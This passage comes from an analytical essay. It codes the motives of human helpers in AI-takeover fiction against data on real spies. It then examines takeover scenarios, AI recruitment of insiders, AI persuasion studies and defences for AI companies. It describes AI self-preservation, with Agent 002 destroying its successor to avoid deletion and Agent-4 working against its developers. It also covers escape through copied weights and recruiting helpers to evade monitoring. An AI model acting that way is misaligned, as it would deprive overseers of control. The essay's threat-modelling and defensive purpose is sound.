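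The count includes only works in which an identifiable human helper matters to the main plot. It includes one helper per work, the first to give significant help, so that a long television series does not outweigh a short story. The editors' summaries rarely mention these helpers, so the codings are based on the works' plots.

This leaves 13 works and drops 27. Most of the 27 have no human helper, and a few have one who does not meet the definition of a collaborator. In *Her* (2013), a man loves his operating system but does not help it against anyone. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer joins a human rebellion, so most of the help goes the other way. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), Alquist, the last man alive, agrees to dissect robots so that their government can learn how to make more, but no other people are left for him to harm.

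| Work | Helper | Primary motive | Secondary motive | What the helper knew | Did the AI already rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (novels and 1970 film) | Charles Forbin | Coercion | None clear | Knew | Yes |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) | Count Baltar | Ego | None clear | Knew | No |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2004) | Gaius Baltar | Mixed: attachment and ego | None clear | Did not know it was an AI | No |
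| *Blake's 7*, "Headhunter" (1981) | The ship's crew | None: deceived | None | Did not know it was an AI | No |
| *Terminator* series (third film, 2003) | Robert Brewster | Wages | None clear | Knew the AI, not its plan | No |
| *The Memory of Earth* (1992) | Nafai | Ideology | None clear | Knew | Yes |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Cypher | Money | Grievance | Knew | Yes |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Lawrence Robertson | Wages | None clear | Did not know he was helping an AI | No |
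| *Transcendence* (2014) | Evelyn Caster | Attachment | Ideology | Knew | No |
| *The 100* (2014–2020) | Thelonious Jaha | Ideology | None clear | Knew | No |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Wanda Maximoff | Grievance | None clear | Knew the AI, not its plan | No |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) | Sylens | Curiosity | Ego | Knew | No |
| *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) | Rose Chapman | Ideology | None clear | Knew | No |

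Some of these codings are fairly secure. Evelyn Caster connects her dead husband's uploaded mind to the internet and builds a laboratory for it because she wants him back. Rose Chapman hides runaway androids because she thinks they deserve freedom. Nafai kills a helpless man because the Oversoul, the computer that watches over his planet, urges him to.

Other cases are open to dispute. Count Baltar betrays humanity to the Cylons because he expects to rule whoever survives. Power over other people is both a reward and a form of status, so his motive could be money or ego. Sylens helps an AI called HADES raise an army in return for knowledge about a lost civilisation, which could also count as payment. Wanda Maximoff joins the robot Ultron because a weapon made by Tony Stark's company killed her parents. Her motive is revenge, but Stark was never her employer or comrade, so it fits the grievance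 category only loosely.

Thelonious Jaha is the weakest case. He goes looking for a promised City of Light and finds the AI behind it. But he does most of his work for the AI after swallowing a chip that gives it access to his mind, so a strict coder would exclude him as a victim of mind control.

### Comparing them with convicted spies

Three of the 13 do not think they are doing anything wrong. Robert Brewster, an air force general, gives Skynet control of military computers to stop a virus, without knowing that Skynet is responsible for it. Lawrence Robertson runs a company whose central computer turns out to control its robots. The crew in *Blake's 7* take an android aboard because they mistake it for the scientist who made it, whose severed head it is wearing. Convicted spies normally know they are doing something illicit, so the comparison should leave these three out.

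The next table compares the remaining ten with the main motives of the 209 Americans in Herbig's data. The interval is an exact 95 per cent binomial interval. If the underlying share were at the lower limit, a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, a count this low or lower would be equally rare.

| Primary motive | Helpers in fiction (of 10) | 95% interval | American spies (of 209) | Helpers before any takeover (of 7) |
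|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0.3–45% | 49% | 0 |
| Ideology, or divided loyalties | 3 | 7–65% | 25% | 2 |
| Grievance | 1 | 0.3–45% | 13% | 1 |
| Attachment, or ingratiation | 1 | 0.3–45% | 9% | 1 |
| Coercion | 1 | 0.3–45% | 2% | 0 |
| Ego, or thrills and recognition | 1 | 0.3–45% | 2% | 1 |
| Mixed, or curiosity | 2 | 3–56% | No such category | 2 |

With only ten helpers, the intervals are too wide to show the size of a difference, though the count can suggest its direction. The intervals also assume a random sample of stories, but these stories come from a list of famous takeovers.

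Money is the only motive with a noticeable gap. Only one of the ten fictional helpers, Cypher, is coded as acting for money. If half of all fictional helpers did so, as half of the American spies did, a sample of ten would include one or none only about 1 per cent of the time. But the size of the gap depends on the coding. Treating Count Baltar's hoped-for power and Sylens's knowledge as payments would raise the total to three, and a sample of ten would include three or fewer about 19 per cent of the time. Recoding Cypher, whose "money" is really escape from a miserable life, would lower the total from one to zero. Money is rarer than among the spies under all these codings, but the evidence for a gap ranges from fairly strong to weak. The American record probably overstates money, which would make the true gap smaller.

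None of the ten characters works for a small payment, though many of the low-level agents hired for Russia did. Cypher and Count Baltar expect far more.

Fiction does not seem to show coercion too often. Forbin is the only coerced helper, and even if coercion were as rare in fiction as in Herbig's data, a sample of ten would include at least one case about one time in five. Recruits are the fairer comparison, and coercion played some part for two of the 27 Americans recruited after 1990. At that rate, a sample of ten would include at least one case slightly more than half the time. Forbin also serves a machine that already rules, so excluding stories set after a takeover would leave no coerced helpers.

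Ideology is about as common among the ten helpers as among the spies, and the direction of any difference depends on a few borderline people. Excluding Jaha would change the count of believers from three out of ten to two out of nine. Keeping him and adding two men who are not in the table would make it five out of 12. One is the head of a robotics company in *Singularity* (2017), who joins the computer that is exterminating humanity but is left out because he does so by uploading his mind into it. The other is the warrior Helis in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, who leads a cult that worships HADES but is left out because Sylens helped HADES first.

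The believers differ from the spies more clearly in what they believe in. Nafai and Jaha believe in the AI itself, like most of the believers discussed earlier. Rose Chapman is closer to Ana Montes, because she acts for a mistreated group rather than a leader.

Attachment motivated 9 per cent of the spies. In fiction, it is the main motive for one helper and half the motive for another, Gaius Baltar. Adding Caleb from *Ex Machina* would make it look more common in fiction, but he is only one case, and the editors did not list the film. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes men's relationships with feminised machines as a recurrent plot in science fiction, citing *Her* and the Victorian novel *Tomorrow's Eve*, in which a scientist builds a female android for a lovelorn aristocrat. Neither plot requires the man to betray anyone. Attachment to machines may therefore be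 common in fiction even if it seldom leads a character to work against other people.

Grievance is the primary motive of one character in the table, Wanda Maximoff, as expected if fiction matches the record. Her grievance is of a looser kind, and if it doesn't count, the table has no cases. Even then, the evidence that fiction neglects grievance would be weak, because if the true share were 13 per cent, a sample of ten would have no cases about a quarter of the time. Cypher has grievance as a secondary motive.

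Ego is the main motive for only one fictional character, Count Baltar, but that one case makes it look overrepresented compared with its 2 per cent share among real spies. If he were recoded under money, ego would not be the main motive in any of the fictional cases.

Mixed motives are not obviously too rare in fiction either. Four of the ten helpers have more than one motive: Gaius Baltar, Cypher, Evelyn Caster and Sylens. Among real American spies, two-thirds of those who began after 1990 had several known motives, compared with about a third of those who began before 1980, so the fictional share falls between the two. For both fictional helpers and real spies, the number of motives identified probably depends on how much detail is available. A minor helper in a film, who may have only two scenes, has less room for a second motive than Baltar, whose television series runs for dozens of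 hours.

Fiction seems to show money too seldom as a motive, and the evidence for this is strongest for modest sums. The other three or four differences one might have expected from watching films do not find much support here.

### What another list might show

The editors were interested in takeovers, and many of the machines on their list use armies or nuclear weapons. An AI that can conquer by force needs few human helpers. The list omits stories in which recruitment drives the plot, such as *Daemon*, *Eagle Eye* and *Person of Interest*. Adding just *Eagle Eye* and *Tron* would make coercion much more common in the count, so a strong claim about coercion in AI fiction would need a far larger sample.

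AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) is another possible source. It collects works that its compilers thought plausible or evocative enough to be worth considering, along with short draft stories that their writers revise in response to criticism of anything unrealistic. Helpers in those drafts might well work for ordinary pay more often than helpers in films do. If so, the drafts would show what people who study AI consider realistic, rather than what most audiences have seen.

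The rule that a helper must be identifiable also makes money look like a rarer motive in fiction than it is. An AI in a film may pay many drivers, cleaners and technicians who never get a name or a line. They are not counted, although they are the closest match for low-level agents. Limiting each work to one helper has a similar effect. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an arms dealer named Ulysses Klaue sells Ultron the rare metal it needs, but the table lists Wanda Maximoff instead because she joins Ultron first.

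Research on AI in fiction has focused on the machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works in 2019 and found four main hopes about intelligent machines, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope that machines will give people power over others comes with the fear that the machines will rise up. Their scheme covers what people want from AI, but not why some would side with it.

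The largest analysis, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), used a language model to examine 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction and label why an AI or robot made a bad decision. The most common reason, at 14.8 per cent, was that the machine had misinterpreted its instructions. The same method could identify hundreds of human helpers instead of 13. A person would still have to check a sample, because a model could easily misread a character like Cypher.

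Saffari and colleagues studied the robots in the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb, and *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, summarises their results. Of the 108 AI robots in those films, 74 were human-shaped, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level. The films shared a plot in which people treat a self-aware machine as inferior, the machine wants to survive, and humanity comes under threat from something stronger and cleverer.

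Both findings may help explain why motives in AI fiction differ from those of real spies. A robot with a human face can make someone fall in love with it or threaten them in person, whereas an employer who pays strangers through a phone needs no body. In a story about humanity against the machines, a human on the machines' side is an exception who needs explaining. A desire for 300 euros might seem too small an explanation, even though it was enough for many real saboteurs.

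### Why writers might avoid ordinary motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to take scenarios seriously because they make good plots. AISafety.info makes the related point that some very dangerous AI scenarios appear less often in fiction because they would be dull to watch. Fiction may show dull motives too seldom for the same reason. A bookkeeper who approves an odd invoice because she wants to go home could help an AI more than a cult could, but few people would want to watch a story about her.

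Coercion is useful to a writer because it lets a sympathetic character do terrible things without becoming a villain. Shaw and Holloman are the heroes of *Eagle Eye*, and Forbin is the hero of *Colossus*. If Shaw had done the same things for money, the audience would probably want the police to catch him. Threats also come with deadlines, which thrillers need.

Belief is similarly useful for writing villains. In *Person of Interest*, John Greer can explain to the other characters why a machine should govern them, and they can argue back, whereas a mercenary would have less to discuss. Belief also quickly explains why someone would die for an AI, which money can't do. It lets a film such as *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* fill submarines and ministries with enemies without giving each one a backstory.

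These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to invent after the fact, and the count only partly supports them. If writers strongly favoured coercion because it keeps heroes innocent, it should have appeared more than once among ten helpers. Ignorance can keep them innocent too, and it appears more often. The crew in *Blake's 7*, Brewster and Robertson all help an AI without meaning any harm, and Gaius Baltar does not know that he is helping one. Tricking a helper also lets the writer surprise the audience later.

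Greedy villains are common in films, so money can be a dramatic motive. It may be hard to use only when the AI threatens all of humanity. A character who sells one country's secrets to another can expect to spend the money, but someone who betrays the whole species needs a reason to think money will still be useful. Cypher's deal makes sense because the machines also supply the world in which he will be rich.

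### Is it a habit of spy stories?

Burkett writes that coercion and blackmail are easy to understand as reasons for spying, "as seen in countless movies" and in counterintelligence training films. If he is right, films about human recruiters also often use blackmail, so an emphasis on coercion in works such as *Eagle Eye* may have little to do with AI. But he is giving an impression and offers no count, and there seems to be no published count of motives in spy fiction.

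The training films suggest that writers did not invent the emphasis on coercion alone. One of Burkett's examples is the Defense Department's 1954 film *The Enemy Agent & You*. During the Cold War, security officials warned anyone with a clearance that illegal or "deviant" behaviour put them at risk of blackmail. Instructors have good reason to stress this threat, because employees can avoid it by behaving themselves and reporting an approach. Coercion was also more common then, and played some part for one in ten of the Americans who began spying before 1980. Later screenwriters may have kept depicting a danger that had mostly disappeared.

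Burkett also complains that spy fiction replaces dull work with gun battles, car chases and sexual adventures. In his account, a case officer spends many hours preparing and writing up meetings for every hour on the street. Agents have to keep up an ordinary job while meeting the officer's demands, and some burn out or break down. A film that leaves out the dull parts also leaves out much of what keeps an agent going, such as regular pay, habit and a handler's reassurance. This might explain why fiction shows recruitment more often than the years that follow, whether the recruiter is a human or a machine.

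Someone could test this by coding the human recruits in a list of spy films under the same rules. If money is as rare a motive there as in AI stories, the cause is probably drama in general. If it is common there, something about AI, such as the threat to the whole species, is a better explanation. Until someone does this, Burkett's remark is a good reason not to blame AI fiction in particular.

### An AI is not a foreign intelligence service

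Even a large and reliable gap between fiction and real espionage would not prove that fiction is wrong about AI. The spies Herbig studied dealt mostly with states, and money and divided loyalties may dominate the record partly because they are what a state can most easily offer or appeal to. An AI would have different things to offer, so its helpers might have different motives. A film in which a lonely man frees a machine he loves could therefore be a better guide to those motives than the records of past spies.

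The argument is persuasive for attachment and belief, since both depend on who is asking for help. Most convicted spies were active before there were machines they could talk to every evening and grow fond of, so their records can't show how rare attachment to an AI will be as a motive.

This argument is much less persuasive for money. People in debt need cash regardless of who provides it, and Russia's low-level agents took it from strangers on Telegram. An AI with funds could presumably make the same offer. If anyone treats the stories as forecasts, the scarcity of small payments in fiction still looks like a mistake, or at least an omission.

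Coercion could be more or less common with an AI recruiter than with a human one, because an AI might be better at watching its victims but worse at making them a credible promise. Spy records and films are both poor guides to how those differences would balance out. When D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, no one had experience of an AI that recruited people, so he had to guess. If an AI recruiter is too unlike a human one for the old cases to apply, its helpers' motives are more uncertain, but Jones's guess is no more reliable.

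## Judging takeover scenarios that rely on human helpers

D. F. Jones was writing a novel, but some people now write takeover stories as serious forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against learning about AI from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, found that more than half the time he raised the subject, people replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

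Yudkowsky objects that a story can't express uncertainty. In his parody, a hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. A novelist has to pick one, and readers may then treat the invented event as if it had happened somewhere. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this when someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, to suggest that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. He replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

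By this argument, stories can't be used as data on how real people behave. *Ex Machina* is not evidence of how often a lonely programmer would free a machine, and the count of 13 fictional helpers is evidence only about fiction.

Yudkowsky also rejects stories as a starting point. He argues that most of the work in predicting the future is finding the few possibilities that deserve attention, and that someone who begins with *The Matrix* has skipped it. Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, disagrees on this point. Nobody has time to think of every hypothesis, and a story may suggest a serious one that a reader had missed. A commenter replied that asking directly what could happen would work better than storytelling. That may be true, but few people ask systematically, and a possibility found in a novel can still be checked elsewhere. *Avogadro Corp*, for example,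 draws attention to staff who obey forged emails, but finding out how often people do that requires records of real fraud.

Scenarios that aim to be realistic share some of the weaknesses of fiction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the goal of "predictive accuracy", though it acknowledges that the scenario is only "one of many possible futures". Detail makes a scenario easier to criticise but less likely to come true exactly as written. This also applies to the story about an AI called Sable in the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025. A story with five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, has about a 17 per cent chance of happening in full. A low figure for one story does not make a takeover unlikely, because other sequences could lead to the same result. It is more useful to check each step separately,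 and records of real spies and saboteurs can help with any step that needs a person.

### Five questions about a helper

- What access does the help require? Almost anyone can deliver a parcel, but few people can copy the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- What motive does the scenario supply? A scenario may give none, or may give one that would apply equally to thousands of people who would refuse.
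- What does the helper know? Someone who believes a task is lawful needs only wages, while someone who knows it will harm people needs a reason to do it anyway.
- How long must the help last? A threat or a burst of anger may be enough for one evening, but Ana Montes's work for Cuba took 16 years.
- What happens if the helper talks? A courier who knows nothing can reveal very little, whereas one engineer who knows the plan could end it.

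The answers affect one another. It is easy to recruit a stranger for one small job without saying why, as Russia does with its low-level agents. It is much harder to find an engineer with rare access who knows the purpose, helps for years and tells nobody. Montes helped a state in this way, so such helpers exist, but a scenario that relies on several of them should include an explanation of where they come from.

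### Who helps in two published scenarios

*Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025) is an AI's account of its own takeover. The AI, also called Agent 002, learns that its developer, Misanthropic, is training a successor, and fears that the company will then delete it. It destroys the successor in a cyberattack, copies itself to servers around the world, sabotages rival AI projects and starts taking control of robots and power grids.

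Nobody in the story agrees to work for the AI, but three groups help it. Politicians adopt solutions that it feeds them. The company's staff try to prove that the AI had nothing to do with the attack, and the AI attributes this to concern for their reputation. Some of the public cheer it on because they hope for a utopian future. Only these supporters have a clear MICE motive, which is ideology, and they have no special access to offer.

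Growiec's story also has no helpers at a step where a reader would expect them. After people bomb its data centres and cut undersea cables, the AI designs a lethal virus, releases it from virology laboratories in 30 places at once, and makes sure it reaches airports, shopping centres and large events. Growiec doesn't say who makes or carries the virus. Robots might do it, or laboratory staff who think they are doing routine work, but these would be very different plans. If 30 technicians had to help, even unwittingly, any of them might notice something wrong.

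*AI 2027* gives powerful people a larger part. In one of its two endings, "race", the American company OpenBrain keeps using its AI Agent-4 after researchers there find signs that the AI is working against them. Company leaders and government officials do this mainly because they fear that China will overtake the United States. They come to depend on Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, for help with their work and their politics, until losing it would feel like losing a close friend.

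These leaders help the AI unwittingly, mainly out of loyalty to their own country and partly out of attachment. This resembles the recruitment of Montes, who wanted to help Nicaragua and ended up serving Cuba, and it is more believable than a sudden conversion to an AI's cause. The motive would probably be stronger still in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it.

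| Helpers | Access | Motive | What they know | How long they help | If they talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent 002*: politicians | Government decisions | None stated | Not that the AI is steering them | Not stated | They have little to reveal |
| *Agent 002*: company staff | Public credibility | Reputation, as the AI sees it | Unclear | Until they can no longer deny the facts | They turn against the AI too late |
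| *Agent 002*: public supporters | None | Ideology | That the AI is acting for itself | Not stated | Their support is already public |
| *AI 2027*, "race": company and government leaders | Authority over the AI | Fear of China, then dependence on the AI | Warning signs, but not the plan | Years | A leak causes a scandal, but work continues |

Both scenarios depend on people who could stop an AI but have ordinary reasons not to, rather than on a recruited traitor. We can learn little from spy records about how common such people are. Studies of companies that ignored safety warnings would be a better comparison.

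The other ending of *AI 2027* also shows how much can depend on these people's decision. In it, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is working against the company and shuts Agent-4 down.

### An AI compared with a human recruiter

In a different scenario, an AI might recruit people deliberately, as an intelligence officer does. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), considers how well an AI could do this. SCSP is an American think tank that wants American intelligence agencies to use AI in recruiting. It based the report on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry, so the findings are informed opinion, not experimental results.

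SCSP thinks one AI system could develop relationships with hundreds of possible recruits at once. It could remember every conversation word for word, keep up friendly small talk for months and never forget its cover story. It could also search people's posts for signs of debt, resentment or ideological doubt, and test different appeals on different people to learn which work better. A human officer can cultivate only a few people at a time, forgets details, and may slip up when a cover story gets complicated.

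An AI has no body, though, and SCSP believes that agents who risk their lives may need to meet a human being. It describes building enough trust for someone to betray their country as a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". That is hard to reconcile with SCSP's expectation that people will see the AI as an unusually understanding friend. Robert Hanssen's letters to his handlers and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that text alone can create a bond. But agents might feel betrayed, and the bond might break, if they found out that they had risked their lives for a machine.

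In SCSP's own example, a human takes over before the difficult part. The vignette is set in 2028. An AI system finds an unhappy foreign researcher, gives him the code name ALMOND and chats with him on a message board for about a week. An intelligence officer posing as a corporate recruiter then arranges to meet him. SCSP had a language model write this vignette, so Yudkowsky's warning applies to it as much as to any film.

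An AI's inability to offer its helpers a safe refuge is probably a more serious weakness than its lack of a body. When British intelligence closed in on Kim Philby in 1963, he fled to Moscow and lived there until he died. Before a takeover, an AI has no territory, embassy or passports, and it has no prisoners to exchange for a captured helper. It could pretend to represent a state, but the deception would fail once the helper needed rescuing. This hardly matters for a single small task, because the helper doesn't expect to have to flee, but someone who might spend decades in prison is much more likely to ask where they could go.

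Human officers are also losing part of their advantage, because cameras, phone records and face recognition now make it risky for them to meet an agent. SCSP reports that the FBI has placed this kind of surveillance in its highest risk category.

### How well AI persuades

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

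| Persuader | Number | Change in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, and it still won.

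The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also found the slower AI more human-like. An AI posing as a human recruiter would therefore have to choose between keeping its advantage and protecting its disguise. Even with short, slow replies, it would be about as persuasive as an elite debater and could talk to far more people.

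The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that needed help for years would have to keep talking to its helper, and nobody knows whether repeated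 conversations would maintain the effect.

Persuading donors is also very different from recruiting traitors. The donation was legal, most people would approve of it, and it cost at most a pound, which the participant had only just received. An engineer who steals model weights risks prison and has to lie to friends and colleagues. The experiments are good evidence that an AI could get people to listen and do a harmless first favour, but they give little evidence about whether many of those people would go on to commit a crime.

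Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This may matter more for unwitting helpers, because an AI that can give a false reason for a task and be believed may not need to offer them a motive for betrayal.

### When scale matters

An AI's ability to approach thousands of people is most useful when any of them could do the job. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 per cent of the people it approaches reply, 5 per cent of those do a small task, and 10 per cent of those go on to something serious. Ten thousand approaches would produce 100 replies, five small tasks and an average of 0.5 committed helpers. If only 200 people have the access the plan needs, the same rates give the AI about a 1 per cent chance of recruiting even one committed helper.

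The next table changes the rates, all of which are invented.

| Assumption | Average number of helpers from 10,000 strangers | Average number of helpers from 200 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| One of the three rates is three times higher | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| All three rates are three times higher | 13.5 | 0.27 |
| Everyone replies, other rates unchanged | 50 | 1 |

Better persuasion helps most if it works at every stage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised roughly three times as much extra money as canvassers did. If that advantage applied only to the first small task, the AI would still have only a 3 per cent chance of recruiting one of the 200 insiders.

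The last row is the most worrying for an AI company, because its staff already talk to its models all day. An AI inside the company doesn't need a stranger to answer a message. But the row probably exaggerates the danger, because people who reply to an odd message from a stranger are unusually curious, lonely or short of money. If the rate among them is 5 per cent, the rate among all employees is probably much lower.

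It also assumes that one insider in 200 would become a committed helper. Fewer than one in 200 members of the American Communist Party had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Soviet officers didn't approach every member, so their success rate among those they did approach must have been higher, but they were recruiting from people who already admired the Soviet Union. An AI would have to do about as well with employees who mostly have no such loyalty.

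Approaching more people also leads to more reports. If one in 1,000 strangers told the police or a journalist, 10,000 approaches would lead to about ten reports. Those reports may not matter if the messages look like ordinary fraud, which the authorities see constantly. If an AI approached all 200 insiders at a company that had warned them, and one in 20 reported it, there would also be about ten reports, but they would all go to the same security team and be about the same AI. Approaching many people is therefore much less useful against a small group whose members talk to one another.

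The calculation leaves out volunteers. More than half of the American spies who began after 1990 offered their services. An employee who already wanted to free an AI would not need persuasion, so the number of approaches is irrelevant in such cases.

### If a takeover needs few helpers, or none

The low numbers in the table might not be reassuring if a takeover needs only one or two people. A single engineer who copied a model's weights to an outside server could help an AI more than a thousand couriers could. In that case, the loyalty of the least loyal person with access matters more than the average employee's, and a 1 per cent chance of recruiting that person would be alarmingly high for such a serious outcome.

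This is a good objection to dismissing a scenario because most people would refuse. But it also makes the problem easier to defend against, since a company can watch and protect a few posts more closely than a whole workforce. It can give fewer people dangerous access, or require two of them to act together.

A more radical objection is that an AI may need no human helpers. It could steal money, copy itself and attack other computers on its own. In Growiec's story, Agent 002 does most of its work this way, and by 2030 fully automated factories can build what it needs. The AI admits that this was luck, and it isn't sure what it would have done if the robot factories had come later or if the power grid had needed people every day.

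How much human helpers matter depends on the date and the target. SCSP points out that attackers may need a human insider to reach computer networks that are not connected to the internet. Power stations, chip factories and laboratories still need many people, though they may need fewer later. A scenario set in the near future should therefore make clear who does the physical work, which needs less explanation after widespread automation. Even Agent 002 almost loses when people attack its data centres and it runs short of robots. If an AI needs no helpers, the motives of people who might resist it matter more than those of people who might join it.

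### Protecting an AI company against its own staff

Screening for disloyalty is least likely to find unwitting helpers, because they are not disloyal. An engineer who gives an AI more access after a forged message from a manager may have no debts or grievances to discover. The best defence is to check the instruction. Before anyone moves model weights or turns off monitoring, the company could require them to confirm the order in person, or in some other way the AI can't fake.

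Requiring a second person's approval also works whatever the helper's motive, but it works better if the company picks that person at random. Suppose again that each of 200 insiders has a one in 200 chance of being a committed helper. There is about a 26 per cent chance that at least two of them are helpers, and if they found each other, they could approve each other's requests. If the company picked the second person at random, the chance that a helper's request went to another helper would be only one in 200. These figures assume that helpers don't recruit each other, but John Walker, the Navy spy, recruited his brother, his son and a friend.

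Screening people for motives is much less promising. A test that correctly classified 90 per cent of both loyal and disloyal employees would wrongly flag about 20 of the 200 and find at most one real helper. Treating those 20 as suspects might also give some of them a grievance.

A company can also make each motive less useful to a recruiter. It could pay staff who report an offer of money, and if the offer is for a small favour, it could easily pay more than the stranger would. It could weaken blackmail by promising that nobody who reports a threat will lose their job over the secret behind it. Gay Americans became harder to blackmail once exposure no longer meant losing their security clearance.

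Employers need to respond to grievances before an employee's last day, rather than only cutting off access then. Davis Lu had already planted his destructive code when his employer disabled his account, though a colleague reviewing his changes might have found it. Managers could also limit what an employee can do alone after a demotion, as long as they apply the rule to everyone and don't present it as an accusation.

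Someone who is attached to a model, or believes it deserves protection, has the most reason to act when the company is about to delete it, as Caleb does in *Ex Machina*. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which gives an attached employee less reason to try to rescue one. A formal way to object to how the company treats a model might give people who believe it deserves protection a lawful way to act on that belief. Banning everyone who thinks AI systems might matter morally would exclude many loyal people and teach the rest to hide their views.

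AI companies can also record what their own models write to staff, an advantage that counterintelligence services rarely have. The FBI could not listen to most of what Soviet officers told their agents. A company would need people, or a separate AI system, to check the records for flattery, requests for secrecy and small favours that gradually become larger. It could not record employees' conversations at home, on their own phones or with other companies' models.
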